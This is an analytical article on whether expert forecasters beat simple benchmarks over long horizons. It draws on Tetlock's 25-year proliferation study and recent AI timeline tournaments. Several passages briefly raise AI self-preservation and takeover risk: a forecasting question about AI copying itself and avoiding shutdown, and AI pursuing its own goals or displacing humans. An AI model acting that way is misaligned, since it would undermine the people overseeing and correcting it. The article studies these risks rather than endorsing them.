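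The researchers argue that switching to logarithmic scoring would discourage forecasters from missing cataclysms. The effect would be limited, because both rules already reward honest probabilities, but logarithmic scoring gives forecasters a stronger reason to work out whether a small risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Participants in 1997 couldn't have expressed that difference, because their scale had nothing between 0 and 0.1. For future studies, the researchers suggest asking whether an event will ever happen and, if so, by what dates it will be 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have happened.

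A better scoring rule does not supply the missing evidence. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that the methods that improve ordinary forecasts will probably help less and less as events become rarer, and that it could take centuries to learn who was well calibrated. But they argue that governments cannot prepare for every conceivable disaster, so anyone who sets priorities is already relying on probabilities, stated or not.

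### The projection to 50 and 100 years

The researchers claim that proliferation specialists would still beat 50-50 guessing after a century. The curve behind this claim rests on thin data, and it also predicts scores for 50- and 100-year forecasts about proliferation and borders, which nobody made.

Comparing the specialists with 50-50 guessing, which scores 0.25, is also lenient. The base-rate forecast scores *b*(1 − *b*), which is below 0.25 unless exactly half the cases end in change. If proliferation continued at 12% of cases every 25 years, about 23% would have changed after 50 years, and the base-rate forecast would score about 0.17. A specialist who could not tell one country from another could do worse than that and still beat 0.25. Over a century at the same pace, the base-rate forecast would score 0.24, almost the same as 50-50 guessing, but there is no good reason to assume that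 the pace would hold for so long.

### A test that both camps would accept

Tetlock and colleagues think Sceptics and Meliorists could argue over this dataset indefinitely, because Sceptics can call any success a fluke and Meliorists can blame any failure on poor working conditions or an immature science. They propose adversarial collaboration, an approach associated with Kahneman in which opponents design a study together. Each camp must first state the other's case to the other's satisfaction. The two then agree to limit the excuses they will accept afterwards, and say in advance what results they expect and how far each possible result would change their minds.

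The researchers suggest, for example, that Sceptics might expect specialists to have no advantage beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while Meliorists might expect an effect of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both guesses follow a bell curve and the study measured the effect perfectly, an observed effect of exactly 0.40 would be about 800 times more probable on the Meliorists' view than on the Sceptics'. With a sampling error of 0.2, roughly what 23 independent cases would give, the ratio falls to about three. Even if the two camps had agreed on these predictions beforehand, a study of this size would have given them little reason to change their minds much.

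Choosing the questions would be hard too, because nobody can define the full set to sample fairly from. Tetlock and colleagues propose that each camp nominate difficult but fair questions for the other, so that their biases offset each other. The camps would also have to agree on who the specialists must beat, because a less educated comparison group would make expertise look more valuable. Outside reviewers would then mark down anyone who dismissed unwelcome results without offering a new prediction to test.

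In their reply, the researchers raise the possibility of a follow-up tournament from 2024 to 2049, but there is no public sign that it has begun. Tetlock's *Vita* (2025) lists publications into 2026, including a trial of adversarial collaboration on AI risk, but nothing from a new 25-year test. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, describes expert panels on AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk in *About FRI* and does not list the tournament. The survey by Williams and colleagues is the closest to a follow-up, but its main question was about a single catastrophe by a single date, so it cannot show whether specialists are still better at forecasting differences between countries.

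## What does the study imply for long-range forecasts about AI?

Tetlock's study included no forecasts about AI, so applying its results to AI means extrapolating from forecasts about nuclear proliferation and borders. That extrapolation is weak for the forecasts people argue about most, such as the year AI will match human professionals, because those questions lack most of the features that helped the proliferation specialists. It is somewhat stronger for slower-moving questions about how governments will respond to AI. But specialists had an advantage on proliferation and none on borders, so the study gives as much reason to expect no advantage on those questions as to expect one.

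### Which conditions carry over

The most obvious difference is that Tetlock chose outcomes that rarely change, while performance on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) changes quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release.

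Proliferation specialists could also rely on causes that had stayed much the same for half a century. AI progress has some regularities too. The RAND reviewers note that the supply of computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have held up in practice. But they found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Specialists may understand why models improve without knowing how much improvement it would take to transform the economy or endanger anyone.

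The specialists' lead on nuclear proliferation came from telling dangerous cases from safe ones. Whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2050 is a question about a single case, like the study's question about nuclear war, so forecasters have no cases to tell apart.

Unlike a nuclear test, which is easy to verify, AGI is also hard to define. The RAND review uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, and that AI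 is a poor fit because they take so much work to write. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, but this takes even more work.

Forecasters can also resolve a question by vote. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants predict when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The vote gives the question a definite answer, but participants have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the technology.

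### A fast capability and a slow institution

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. When a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Most of the increase that forecasters had expected over eight months happened in less than three weeks.

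Suppose someone asked whether each of 20 governments will, by 2051, require a licence to train the most powerful AI systems. This question looks more like Tetlock's. It covers many cases, anyone can check the answers against published laws, and a specialist could study how each government has regulated other technologies. It is less clear whether changes would be rare or would have the same causes in every country.

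Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show that technical predictions about AI can hold up while political ones fail. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote a detailed account of the next five years. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then develop into agents. Most of its political and cultural predictions failed, including a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete independently.

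Nardo concludes that politics is much harder to forecast than capabilities. But these failures all came from expecting too much change, and predicting that institutions would stay as they were would have been right. Predicting no change would have failed badly on capabilities, where following the trend worked better. The no-change forecast is therefore much harder to beat on institutional questions, as it was for Tetlock's participants at five years, and specialists have to show that they can identify the few institutions that will change. Kokotajlo is also a favorable example for technical forecasting, because people revisited his predictions after they had started to come true.

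### When the risk itself changes

Tetlock and colleagues compared their participants' longer forecasts with a formula that compounds a constant risk. If the risk changes from year to year, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is instead

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*_*T*)

where *f*₁ is the risk in the first year, *f*₂ the risk in the second, and so on, each assuming that the event has not yet happened. Small differences in how the risk develops then matter a great deal. In this invented example, the risk starts at 1% a year:

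| Annual risk | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every five years | 5% | 9% |
| Stays at 1% | 5% | 22% |
| Doubles every five years | 5% | 81% |

The first five years don't distinguish these cases, so a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on five-year questions and still be wrong by a factor of nine at 25 years.

With AI, the risk could plausibly rise if AI speeds up AI research, which the RAND reviewers consider the most relevant warning sign of sudden gains in capability. It could also fall if governments impose effective controls or investment stops. Someone whose 25-year forecast about AI departs from the constant-risk formula may therefore be reasoning better than someone who follows it.

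### The closest direct evidence

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, comes closest to a direct test. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The longest of these forecasts looked only about three years ahead, less than the shortest horizon in Tetlock's study.

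Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and on three benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension of long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
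|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts did better on AI, but this is weak evidence that they understood it better. Language models improved faster than expected on all four tests, so the results are closer to one surprise than four, and anyone who expected rapid progress, for whatever reason, would have scored well. The climate questions suggest that some of the experts' lead came from general optimism about technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the domain experts overestimated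 it by more.

Across all 38 questions, domain experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving variables. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

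### Can track records identify the best long-range forecasters?

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whether people with good short-range records held distinctive views about the distant future. If the most accurate participants had all thought that AI posed little danger, for example, that would have been a reason to worry less. But the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risks by 2100 (risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) were all close to zero.

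Nobody yet knows whose forecasts for 2100 are right, so track records could still turn out to predict long-range accuracy. For now, they can't settle the disagreement, because the participants with the best scores disagree about as much as the whole group does. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which would hide a weak relationship if there were one.

Shortly before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had noted that feedback on forecasts of existential risk comes slowly and that it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome. Someone may forecast next year's benchmark scores very well by extending a trend line, but that skill has little to do with judging whether an AI system will pursue goals of its own or whether governments will manage to stop it. Tetlock's study avoided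 this problem only by waiting 25 years for the outcomes.

### A long argument with little convergence

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so strongly about AI. It involved 11 people who were concerned about the technology and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard.

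Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Both sides thought powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by then, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

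The groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Proliferation specialists could compare one country's weapons programme with another's, so they did not need to choose between such distant precedents.

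Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change minds on both sides. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about 1.2 points. Views were much closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years.

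Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, so this was not simply a disagreement between specialists and generalists. The concerned experts were chosen because they were worried about AI, and they came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Their 20% therefore does not represent what AI specialists in general believed.

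### How quickly AI forecasts move

LEAP began in 2025 and should eventually provide a much larger record. For now, the most useful tally of its 2026 results is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was also well above average, but AI had reached 53% a year before that. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd reports none.

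Many panel members have since raised their expectations. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the panel to recognise AGI in 2050, assuming it did so before 2100, and the median superforecaster said 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030. The disagreement has reversed since 2022, when superforecasters were more doubtful than experts about AI progress.

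The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its estimates further. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". METR then estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

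All of them now think that AI able to replace a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR was itself unsure of its estimate and would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Forecasters should change their minds when strong evidence arrives, but a forecast that one report can move by a year or more is a poor basis for plans that assume it won't change. The proliferation specialists' 1997 forecasts were still fairly accurate after 25 years without revision.

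The RAND reviewers found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they think this consistency strengthens the signal. It probably does so less than they suggest, because the people behind all three react to the same news. The reviewers also acknowledge that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. Forecasters can't simply correct for a permanent tendency to be too cautious either, because *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards predicting faster progress.

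### More like bombs or more like borders?

The case for listening to AI specialists is that they may know something about causes that outsiders don't, as the proliferation specialists apparently did. Training a more capable model takes identifiable ingredients, as building a nuclear bomb does, and specialists can track them. The essayist Scott Alexander goes further in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, suggesting that the arrival of AGI may involve almost no chance, unlike the result of a sports match, because someone who understood AI well enough could tell whether it was within easy reach.

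Even if that is true, today's specialists may not understand AI well enough. Todd describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of a Millennium solution within the year at 5%. AI appears to have solved one that September, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls the field a "forecasting anomaly", in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail.

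The date of AGI also depends on decisions about investment, regulation and international rivalry, and the AI Futures Project explicitly leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Those decisions look more like border disputes, because their causes differ from case to case and they have few close precedents. If AI forecasts turn out like the border forecasts, specialists will still beat crude benchmarks for some years, but well-read generalists will do just as well.

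The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two. Specialists' knowledge seems most useful for predicting what the next few years of training will produce, and least useful for predicting what companies and governments will do with the results. Neither comparison supports trusting a specialist's date for AGI several decades away. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happens, the domain experts will get the better Brier score (about 0.83, against 0.98 for the superforecasters), but both groups will have done far worse than someone who answered 50%.
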